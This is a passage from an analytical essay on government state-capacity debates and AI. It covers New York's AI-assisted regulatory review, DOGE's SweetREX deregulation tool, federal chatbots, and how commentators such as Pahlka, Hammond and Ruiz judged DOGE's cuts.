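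New York has gone furthest among the states. RegLab's methods helped the governor's office search 18 million words of legal text, according to Stanford Law School's *Cutting Red Tape* (2026). PoliticsNY's *Hochul announces ‘regulatory reset’ aimed at reviewing state regulations* (2026) reported that the tool had identified thousands of regulations for review. In July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered agencies to carry out that review. Orrick's *New York governor directs agencies to review outdated regulations* (2026) lists targets including rules that require faxes, cheques, multiple printed copies or signatures in ink. King's *New York trying to purge some outdated regulations* (2026) reported that by late October the state was clearing out regulations about the Y2K bug.

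The first wave of changes, in June, followed suggestions from agencies and businesses, according to NFIB's *“Express NY” Program Rolls Out First Wave of Regulatory Reforms* (2026), so AI doesn't deserve all the credit. Repealing obsolete rules was also slower than finding them. A notice reproduced by Public Personnel Law (2026) shows that the state's Labor Department had to propose a formal new rule to remove obsolete ones. Repealing outdated statutes takes a bill, and Bloomberg Government's *NY Business Group Pushing AI Effort To Scrub Old Regulatory Laws* (2025) described one that state legislator Alex Bores was preparing with a business group's support.

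Other governments have made larger claims with less evidence. Ohio said a Deloitte tool had helped it remove five million words, a third of its state code, but Hariri and Ho pointed out that nobody had systematically evaluated such efforts. StateScoop's *Agentic AI pilot to help Virginia cut, update state regulations* covered the launch of Virginia's trial of AI agents to trim its regulations.

In Washington, DOGE had its own deregulation tool, and the Department of Transportation planned to write new rules with Google's Gemini. PYMNTS's *Government by AI* (2026) reported that the department hoped to cut drafting from months or years to minutes. The department's top lawyer told staff "We want good enough", according to meeting notes quoted in Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations* (2026). Rules drafted faster would still need public comment and legal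 review, and a court can throw out a badly reasoned rule. Faster drafting could also make rules accumulate more quickly, since a department that can write a rule in minutes has less reason to ask whether it needs one.

### Hammond's advice to the budget office

In December 2023, Hammond submitted comments on the White House budget office's draft guidance for agencies' use of AI. In *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of AI*, Hammond (2023) shared Pahlka's worry that the new AI officers and boards might become another layer of approval. He suggested that the government approve common AI services once for all agencies, as it already does for cloud computing through the FedRAMP programme. Each agency's AI officer could then concentrate on unusual or custom-built systems.

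He also wanted a survey of which federal jobs AI could help with and where Congress would have to change the law. Although he hopes for a smaller state, he was careful about staff cuts and wrote that the goal should not be to downsize "per se". His example was the Federal Trade Commission, where about 30 lawyers police competition in all of American health care and may have to read tens of thousands of a drug company's emails. A model could pick out the most suspicious emails for a lawyer to check.

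Hammond thought this was urgent because AI would increase the demands on government. The Food and Drug Administration approves around 50 new drugs in a typical year, and he doubted that it could handle 500 or 5,000 without AI of its own.

He also proposed "Inspector General-GPT", an AI system that would track what agency staff do and report to Congress in near real time. This could help if it measured how long claimants waited for their money, but it could make the problem Pahlka describes worse if it compared every action with the manual, because officials would have even more reason to follow the manual.

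### Whether AI makes the debate obsolete

In September 2024, Ruiz hosted Hammond and Pahlka on a panel in San Francisco, which Statecraft published as *How to Build State Capacity* (2024). One question was whether AI would make the state-capacity debate obsolete. Both guests' written work suggests it won't. If Hammond is right that applications will surge, agencies will need more capacity than they have now. On Pahlka's account, an agency that doesn't understand its own systems will struggle to use AI well.

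But a capable enough AI might supply the understanding that the agency lacks. Cowen pushed Pahlka toward this view in Conversations with Tyler's *Jennifer Pahlka on Reforming Government* (2025, recorded in March). He asked how government should prepare for AGI, and whether that just meant firing a lot of people. Pahlka answered that benefits staff spend their days on paperwork and could spend them listening to clients instead. Cowen replied that AGI could do the listening too, and would judge cases better. He argued that if it was fairer than a human official, people should accept it even if they disliked it. When she brought up empathy, he said that chatbots were already great at it.

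Pahlka admitted that the prospect of AGI was disrupting her thinking. She still held that government leaves many needs unmet and that staff could work on those. Cowen was probably closer to right about what AI can do, and the models have improved a lot since. Pahlka's point about unmet needs still holds, but it doesn't show that people rather than AI would have to meet them.

Cowen and Pahlka also discussed who would run the AI. Cowen suggested that buying it from companies could amount to mass privatisation, because the US government doesn't have its own. Pahlka thought this might happen unless agencies hired people who could manage the technology. She said they now buy software as a finished product, the way they buy pencils, sometimes after spending five years writing requirements. If agencies don't hire these people, government could end up handing its work to companies, as Hammond hopes,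 but without first becoming competent, which he thinks is necessary.

### Whom officials should answer to

The definition of state capacity leaves open who sets the government's goals. Hammond has noted that the left and the right understand the term differently. A conservative who complains about weak capacity may mean that officials resist an elected president, while a progressive may mean that a programme Congress funded never reaches the people it was meant to help.

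Henry Farrell, a political scientist, draws a related distinction in Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*. One kind of reform tries to make officials obey the people at the top, and Ball's agents, which carry out orders exactly, would suit it. The other kind trusts officials more and gives them room to respond to the public and fix obvious problems. Farrell thinks the two are nearly opposites and that people confuse them because both use the same words. He concedes that supporters of the second kind have a vaguer idea of what AI is for. They also have to explain what happens when officials and voters disagree about what obviously needs fixing, since voters can't remove a civil servant.

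Farrell allows that some tools could serve both camps, and clearing out obsolete rules is the clearest example. A fax requirement hinders a president's order as much as an official's good idea. Faster government could also help both. Pahlka argues that voters are now always reacting to what government did two administrations ago. If a policy took effect within one term, voters could reward or punish the politicians who chose it, even if officials had more freedom in carrying it out.

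Pahlka's most ambitious proposal is for legislators to set the goal and let the agency decide how to reach it. The main obstacle, which she acknowledges, is that legislators often write detailed rules because they can't agree on a goal. One may want a health programme to keep people out of emergency rooms while another wants it to hold down costs, but both can vote for the same procedures. Cowen argued that because results are slow and hard to measure, accountability for results tends to turn back into accountability for process, even in successful private companies. Pahlka partly agreed, and said that agencies should change their targets whenever the targets stop helping. Congress would have to trust agencies much more than it does now to allow that.

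The two kinds of reform are hardest to combine when it comes to firing people. A president who wants obedience will want the power to fire officials who resist. Pahlka would make it easier to fire poor performers but would protect a government scientist whose findings the president dislikes.

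## How these writers judged DOGE

DOGE was a rough test of these writers' two main arguments, because it used AI to look for rules to repeal and people around it hoped AI could take over officials' work.

### What DOGE did with AI

DOGE's most ambitious tool searched for regulations that no statute required. The *Washington Post* obtained a July 2025 presentation about it, and Lambert's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations* reprinted parts of the newspaper's report. DOGE planned to run about 200,000 federal regulations through the tool, mark roughly half for repeal, and finish by 20 January 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's return to office.

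The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) tried it early. According to the presentation, the tool completed decisions on 1,083 sections of HUD's rules in under two weeks. An employee who took part told the *Post* that it made several errors, including a couple where it misread the text and wrongly flagged a rule as going beyond the law. The models that Hariri and Ho tested on unemployment law made similar mistakes. One employee's recollection can't establish an error rate, but misreadings matter because the tool works by comparing rules with statutes.

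FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* covered internal documents that became public in May 2026. Staff called the tool SweetREX, after Christopher Sweet, a DOGE associate. It recommended keeping, deleting or partly deleting each provision. Lawyers then reviewed the recommendations, and HUD staff made the final decision. But the instructions treated deletion as the default, and anyone who disagreed had to write down why. HUD's guide for reviewers, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), describes a spreadsheet with one row per section and yellow cells for objections.

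This reverses the incentive that Pahlka complains about, since an official now has to justify keeping a requirement rather than dropping it. That could be useful where the tool's analysis of the law is accurate, but a wrong deletion goes through unless a reviewer getting through 100 sections a day notices it.

DOGE also estimated that the tool would cut the time needed to review more than 100,000 public comments from 36 hours to 2.4. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that this work often took weeks, even on rules the department was trying to rush. If DOGE meant 36 hours of staff time in total, its estimate works out to about 1.3 seconds per comment without the tool.

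The January 2026 deadline has passed, but it isn't clear that HUD has repealed any rules based on the tool's recommendations. The department's inventory of AI systems doesn't list SweetREX, and its press office didn't answer FedScoop's questions.

Even less is known about a project to give federal work to AI agents. In April 2025 Anthony Jancso, one of DOGE's earliest recruiters, advertised for engineers in a chat group for former employees of the data-analysis company Palantir. He described the project as "orthogonal" to DOGE. Haskins and Elliott report in *A DOGE Recruiter Is Staffing a Project to Deploy AI Agents* that he claimed to have identified more than 300 highly standardised roles, and said agents could free at least 70,000 full-time workers for "higher-impact work" within a year. Several readers replied with clown emojis. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, said agents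 were too unreliable and that nobody could get to 70,000 without "funny math".

Agents have improved a great deal since then, so Etzioni's point about reliability is weaker now. A federal employee who knew government contracting raised a more lasting problem. Agencies do similar jobs under quite different procedures, so an agent built for one office may not work in another. It is unclear what became of Jancso's project, but in 2025 the federal workforce shrank by more than three times his figure of 70,000 anyway.

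The chatbots have the best-documented record. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and much federal purchasing, had been developing one for months before DOGE sped up its release. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk’s DOGE is reportedly automating government tasks with an AI chatbot*, put the early rollout at about 1,500 workers. GSA then evaluated the first five weeks of wider use, in March and April 2025. About 35 percent of its employees tried the chatbot, half of those users sent it six prompts or fewer, and only 2 percent of employees used it daily. In a survey, a third of respondents said inaccurate content kept them from using it more, and a third said the same of poor output. Frequent users were more likely to answer, so the results may be too favorable.

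This was a weak start, but the agency continued the work. U.S. Digital Corps' *GSA accelerating government AI adoption with USAi* traces USAi, a later platform, partly to lessons from the early chatbot. Bordoloi (2026), in *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*, reported that more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026. DOGE can take some credit for how quickly the chatbot was first released, but not for the idea.

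### Ruiz changes his mind

Ruiz had hoped for more from DOGE than most of the state-capacity camp did. When he published Statecraft's *50 Thoughts on DOGE* in March 2025, he rated his own confidence as "low to medium" and listed what he had got wrong. He had expected something like an advisory commission, and he had listened too much to Ramaswamy, who wanted to target regulation. Musk's DOGE focused instead on two numbers, federal employees and dollars saved. Ruiz had heard that it was steering its staff towards projects with a figure attached. He thought both numbers were easy to game, and that the savings that sound best to the public do little for state capacity.

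To meet the headcount target, DOGE fired the people who were easiest to fire. Federal layoff rules protect long-serving staff, while "probationary" employees, who have recently been hired or promoted, have few rights of appeal. Ruiz had predicted in December 2024 that across-the-board cuts would run into these rules. At the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on advanced chips, DOGE dismissed about 15 of some 500 staff. Ruiz thought at least a handful of them were among the people best placed to keep the most powerful AI technology out of China's hands.

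He argued that firing recent hires makes sense if the problem is simply that government employs too many people, but doesn't help if managers can't fire bad employees or procedure constrains the good ones. Ruiz had urged the new administration to make hiring easier as well, but DOGE ignored hiring. The administration also closed the Presidential Management Fellowship, a small programme that brought in new graduates without the usual delays.

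Ruiz's harshest criticism was of the damage at the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which he called "truly egregious". DOGE had cut the agency's most effective programmes and forced out the chief economist, whose job was to make the agency more efficient. Musk said DOGE had restored money for Ebola prevention after cutting it by accident, but Ruiz wrote that DOGE had not restored it. Ruiz was also critical of the old USAID. He had catalogued years of audits that found it couldn't track its money in Afghanistan, and he thought a merger with the State Department might eventually produce a better agency. He also noted that Peter Marocco, who was running USAID, had tried many of the same things in Trump's first term, so DOGE was not the only cause.

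He liked that DOGE had brought in talented technologists such as Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb, to fix particular systems. He also liked that it was joining up the tax authority's data and had frightened the large contractors that profit from wasteful purchasing, and he welcomed the end of many contracts with politically aligned non-profits. He declined to say whether DOGE would do more good than harm.

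Readers attacked Ruiz from both sides. In Statecraft's *Highlights from the Comments on "50 Thoughts on DOGE"*, he replied that he was trying to call "balls and strikes", and asked whether an outside observer in 1935 could have said if the New Deal would turn out well. A commenter objected that Roosevelt had worked through laws that Congress passed. This is a good objection about legality, but it doesn't settle how soon anyone can judge the results. Some results were visible immediately, since people abroad had stopped receiving aid.

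Ruiz was more negative later in 2025. He wrote in Statecraft that he had "rather overrated" the talent entering DOGE. He said some of its engineers were impressive, but there weren't many, and DOGE gave plenty of them the wrong goals. He also argued that DOGE had increased bureaucracy. A government employee agreed in the comments, estimating that three new steps around the travel system had added about ten hours of staff time a week.

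### Cutting the workforce without cutting the work

Pahlka's main complaint was that DOGE left the rules in place. In a June 2025 essay, which The Jackpot's *What DOGE Didn't Do* excerpts at length, she wrote, "They cut the workforce without cutting the work." DOGE had meant to bring software development in-house, which she thought wise and long overdue, and to let software replace some staff. But it cut the contracts and the staff, usually without a plan, and the software didn't arrive.

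She compared this with the Clinton administration's "reinventing government" programme, which Vice President Al Gore led in the 1990s. John Kamensky, who worked on it, had told Ruiz that reformers hoped to simplify the rules for hiring and purchasing so that agencies could manage with fewer staff. Congress "ate dessert first" and cut the staff without simplifying the rules. Many of the staff who were cut then came back as contractors, who weren't counted as federal employees.

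Pahlka thinks DOGE gave up on software because building it in government is hard. New systems still need many months of security approvals, and she had expected DOGE to tackle those delays. DOGE had a friendly Congress and could pressure compliance officers in ways that Democratic reformers, worried about propriety, would not. She had predicted that Musk would meet his match in government reform, and thinks she was largely right, except that "the mistake I made was assuming he would actually try."

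Later that year, she told Big Think that, from what she had heard, Musk wanted quick results and had no confidence that Congress would act. He may have been right about Congress, but without it DOGE could not change the statutes behind much of the work.

In *A conversation with Jen Pahlka*, Pahlka told the public administration scholar Don Moynihan that she wanted reformers to keep DOGE's ambition and speed, not become its opposite. She credited DOGE with making some civil servants less afraid of risk, though she called parts of its work careless and sometimes heartbreaking. She also said that it was "simply ignoring" procedures instead of dismantling them, and worried that its opponents would rebuild everything as it was before. Moynihan argued for a sharp public contrast with DOGE, because conflict gets attention.

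Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue that speculation about AGI helped inspire DOGE, which would explain why staff left before the software was ready. On this reasoning, an agency could manage with fewer staff now because machines would soon do most office work. Their case rests partly on one unnamed source. Jancso's advertisement fits it loosely, since he expected AI agents to take over a great deal of work within a year. But his December 2024 message recruiting for DOGE itself promised an efficient government and a budget cut by a third, which many Republicans had wanted long before AI chatbots became popular. Vought's wish for a smaller workforce also predates DOGE. Belief in AGI may have made some of the people involved less worried about the consequences, but the cuts can be explained without it.

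### Hammond's silence on the results

In March 2025, after DOGE's first weeks, Ruiz reported that Hammond still expected its founding order to improve technology across the federal government. Ruiz himself thought it was still unclear whether it would.

Hammond had also pointed out that the left's and the right's ideas of state capacity are compatible. Ruiz took this as a criticism of DOGE as too narrow. DOGE had adopted the right's idea, in which officials obey the president, but a government as effective as Singapore's also needs better-paid civil servants with more freedom to act.

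A later verdict on DOGE from Hammond or his colleagues at the foundation is hard to find. His own theory seems to imply a harsh one, since an agency that loses staff but keeps all its duties is much like the under-resourced offices he had warned about. He could answer that Musk never tried the plan, because the modernisation was supposed to come before the cuts. That would be a fair defence of the theory, but it would suggest that he misjudged the people who would carry out the plan when he was optimistic in January.

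### The libertarians disagree

The libertarians had wanted many of these cuts for decades, but most were still disappointed. Boehm (2025), in *Why DOGE Failed*, asked seven budget experts what had gone wrong. Ryan Young of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, said DOGE "got the order of operations wrong". Federal civilian pay is less than $300 billion a year, while his institute estimates the cost of regulation at well over $1 trillion. By cutting staff first, DOGE left businesses facing the same rules with fewer officials to process their applications. Pahlka's complaint is very similar, though Young would repeal much more than she would.

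Veronique de Rugy of the Mercatus Center thought DOGE had overlooked the job that best suited its data skills, which was reducing improper payments in Medicare and Medicaid. These came to $101.4 billion in 2023, about 40 percent of the federal total. Romina Boccia of Cato blamed DOGE's shortcomings on the decision to bypass Congress, which controls spending, instead of giving it a package of cuts to vote on. Jessica Riedl pointed out that the administration had fired inspectors general, whose job is to find waste.

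Ryan Bourne, also at Cato, offered a partial defence. He said that "nobody was talking about cutting anything" before the election, so the outcome might still be better than it would have been without DOGE. Boehm made a similar point that November, when he wrote in Reason that DOGE had changed the conversation about wasteful spending. But more talk about spending is a small gain compared with the jobs and programmes lost, and it could have turned people against cuts as easily as towards them.

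Boehm's colleague Christian Britschgi was sorry to see DOGE go. In Reason's *A Dirge for DOGE*, he accepted that it had mostly failed and that agencies had done most of the administration's deregulation without it. But he had never expected Trump to cut anything, and by November 2025 the president was imposing tariffs and taking government stakes in private companies. DOGE, by contrast, had at least been "stumbling in a more libertarian direction".

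In *Why DOGE Should Scare Even Advocates of Small Government*, a spring 2025 conversation in The UnPopulist, an online magazine that defends liberal democracy, the libertarian Julian Sanchez argued that DOGE used efficiency mainly as a cover for concentrating power. If a few people in the White House can stop payments through a computer system, fewer officials are involved in carrying out an order, and it becomes harder for Congress or a court to find out what happened. A few months earlier, Ball had described much the same change as something AI agents might make possible. Sanchez thought ordinary databases and dismissals were already enough to begin it.

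He also feared that DOGE would make small-government ideas "toxic for a generation". Econlib's *Why classical liberals should be skeptical of DOGE* raised a similar worry about good ideas in bad hands. Noah Kunin, a progressive technologist who had worked in government, guessed instead that almost any later reform would look brilliant by comparison. Neither of them had much evidence that early.

By 2026 these writers had moved on to arguing about what a Democratic president should copy from DOGE. On a podcast, Thompson asked Klein what a "good DOGE" might do. Klein had always had a low opinion of the original. Metacast's *What Is DOGE's Real Goal?*, which describes his 2025 interview with Ruiz, says DOGE's actions didn't seem to fit any of its declared aims. Klein still called DOGE proof that "you could do a lot more to the state than people thought". Thompson wanted the same approach used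 to free scientists from paperwork at the National Institutes of Health.

The UnPopulist's *No, We Do Not Need a 'Good' DOGE* argues that DOGE got as far as it did largely by breaking the law while Congress let it. It argues that better aims wouldn't fix this method, and that the next president should instead offer Congress more transparency in exchange for more flexibility.

Klein and his critic may have different rules in mind. Some of the constraints on agencies are only habits, such as using fax machines when no one can find a law that requires them, and a bold administration can drop these. Congress's power over spending, however, is in the Constitution. DOGE showed that a president can bypass much of that power too if Congress doesn't object, but a reformer who relied on this would have no good objection when the next president did the same to undo the reforms.

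### The case for removing people first

Some writers on the right approved of where DOGE started. *Dominic Cummings, An Underrated Precedent for DOGE*, an early 2025 essay in From the New World, compares DOGE with the data science team that Cummings set up in Downing Street when he was Boris Johnson's chief adviser. That team was small and cheap, and Cummings considered it extremely successful. The essay shares Pahlka's view that the US government hires badly. About 90 percent of competitive federal jobs relied entirely on résumé screens and applicants' ratings of themselves, and a better method, in which experts assess the candidates, had barely spread in five years. In the essay's interpretation, Musk was betting that modest reforms like this would never spread until somebody radically changed the central offices that control personnel and budgets.

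The slow progress is good evidence that polite reform wasn't working. The British case is weaker support for a purge. Cummings said most of his recruits came in through the ordinary civil service system, which the author admits would not have worked in America. Many of the cleverest soon left because they had better options and didn't want to sit in "rubbish institutions". That suggests a reformer has to change the institution as well as the people in it. DOGE removed many people, but the rules that had kept good applicants out mostly survived.

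Cowen put a longer-term version of the argument to Pahlka on Conversations with Tyler. He suggested that perhaps a large country with separated powers can't reform its procedures in an orderly way, and that Americans will be glad in 8, 12 or 16 years that someone broke things. Pahlka said she was sad that nobody had tried the orderly way. When Cowen asked if she was sure, she replied, "I don't think we really tried." His suggestion can't be tested for years, and he didn't explain why the next administration would replace what was broken with something better.

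### What happened afterwards

Some of the people responsible for DOGE have made modest claims for it. Musk called it only "somewhat successful", and Nate Cavanaugh, who worked for it, said in a deposition in January 2026 that it had not reduced the deficit. Bogardus and Waldman reported that Vought told Congress DOGE had made "some really important strides".

The government's later hiring supports Ruiz. In 2025 a judge ordered it to reinstate 24,000 probationary employees, according to Brookings' *How will we know if DOGE is succeeding?*, though the administration appealed. That December the administration launched the US Tech Force to recruit 1,000 engineers and other specialists for two-year terms, after DOGE had gutted two existing technology programmes. In March 2026 it began a drive for entry-level staff. *The federal government shed 385,000 employees last year* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes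 Kupor's warning that nearly half the workforce is within ten years of retirement age. Early-career workers make up about 7 percent of federal staff, compared with more than 20 percent of all American workers.

Kupor says the cuts and the new hiring belong to one plan to get the right talent into the right jobs. Ruiz raised this possibility in March 2025, writing that DOGE might be doing the painful part first, though he didn't want to rely on it. But a government planning to recruit young technologists had little reason to start by firing the ones it already had.

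A researcher at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, interviewed federal technologists and analysed job listings to study how this affected the government's use of AI. About a quarter of the listings that asked for AI skills dated from 2024 or later, so many AI recruits were still on probation when the firings began. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) adds that DOGE presented AI as a way to cut jobs, which gave the remaining staff a reason to stall its adoption. DOGE's handling of sensitive data probably also made agencies warier of sharing theirs.

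Brookings says only that DOGE "may have" set adoption back, and that caution is sensible. Its *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that 26 agencies reported more uses of AI in 2025 than in 2024, and nine reported some for the first time. Much of that growth might have happened without DOGE, because the models were improving quickly and the White House was pressing agencies to use them. The count also doesn't measure how much work is done with AI, since an agency can list a chatbot that most of its staff have never opened.
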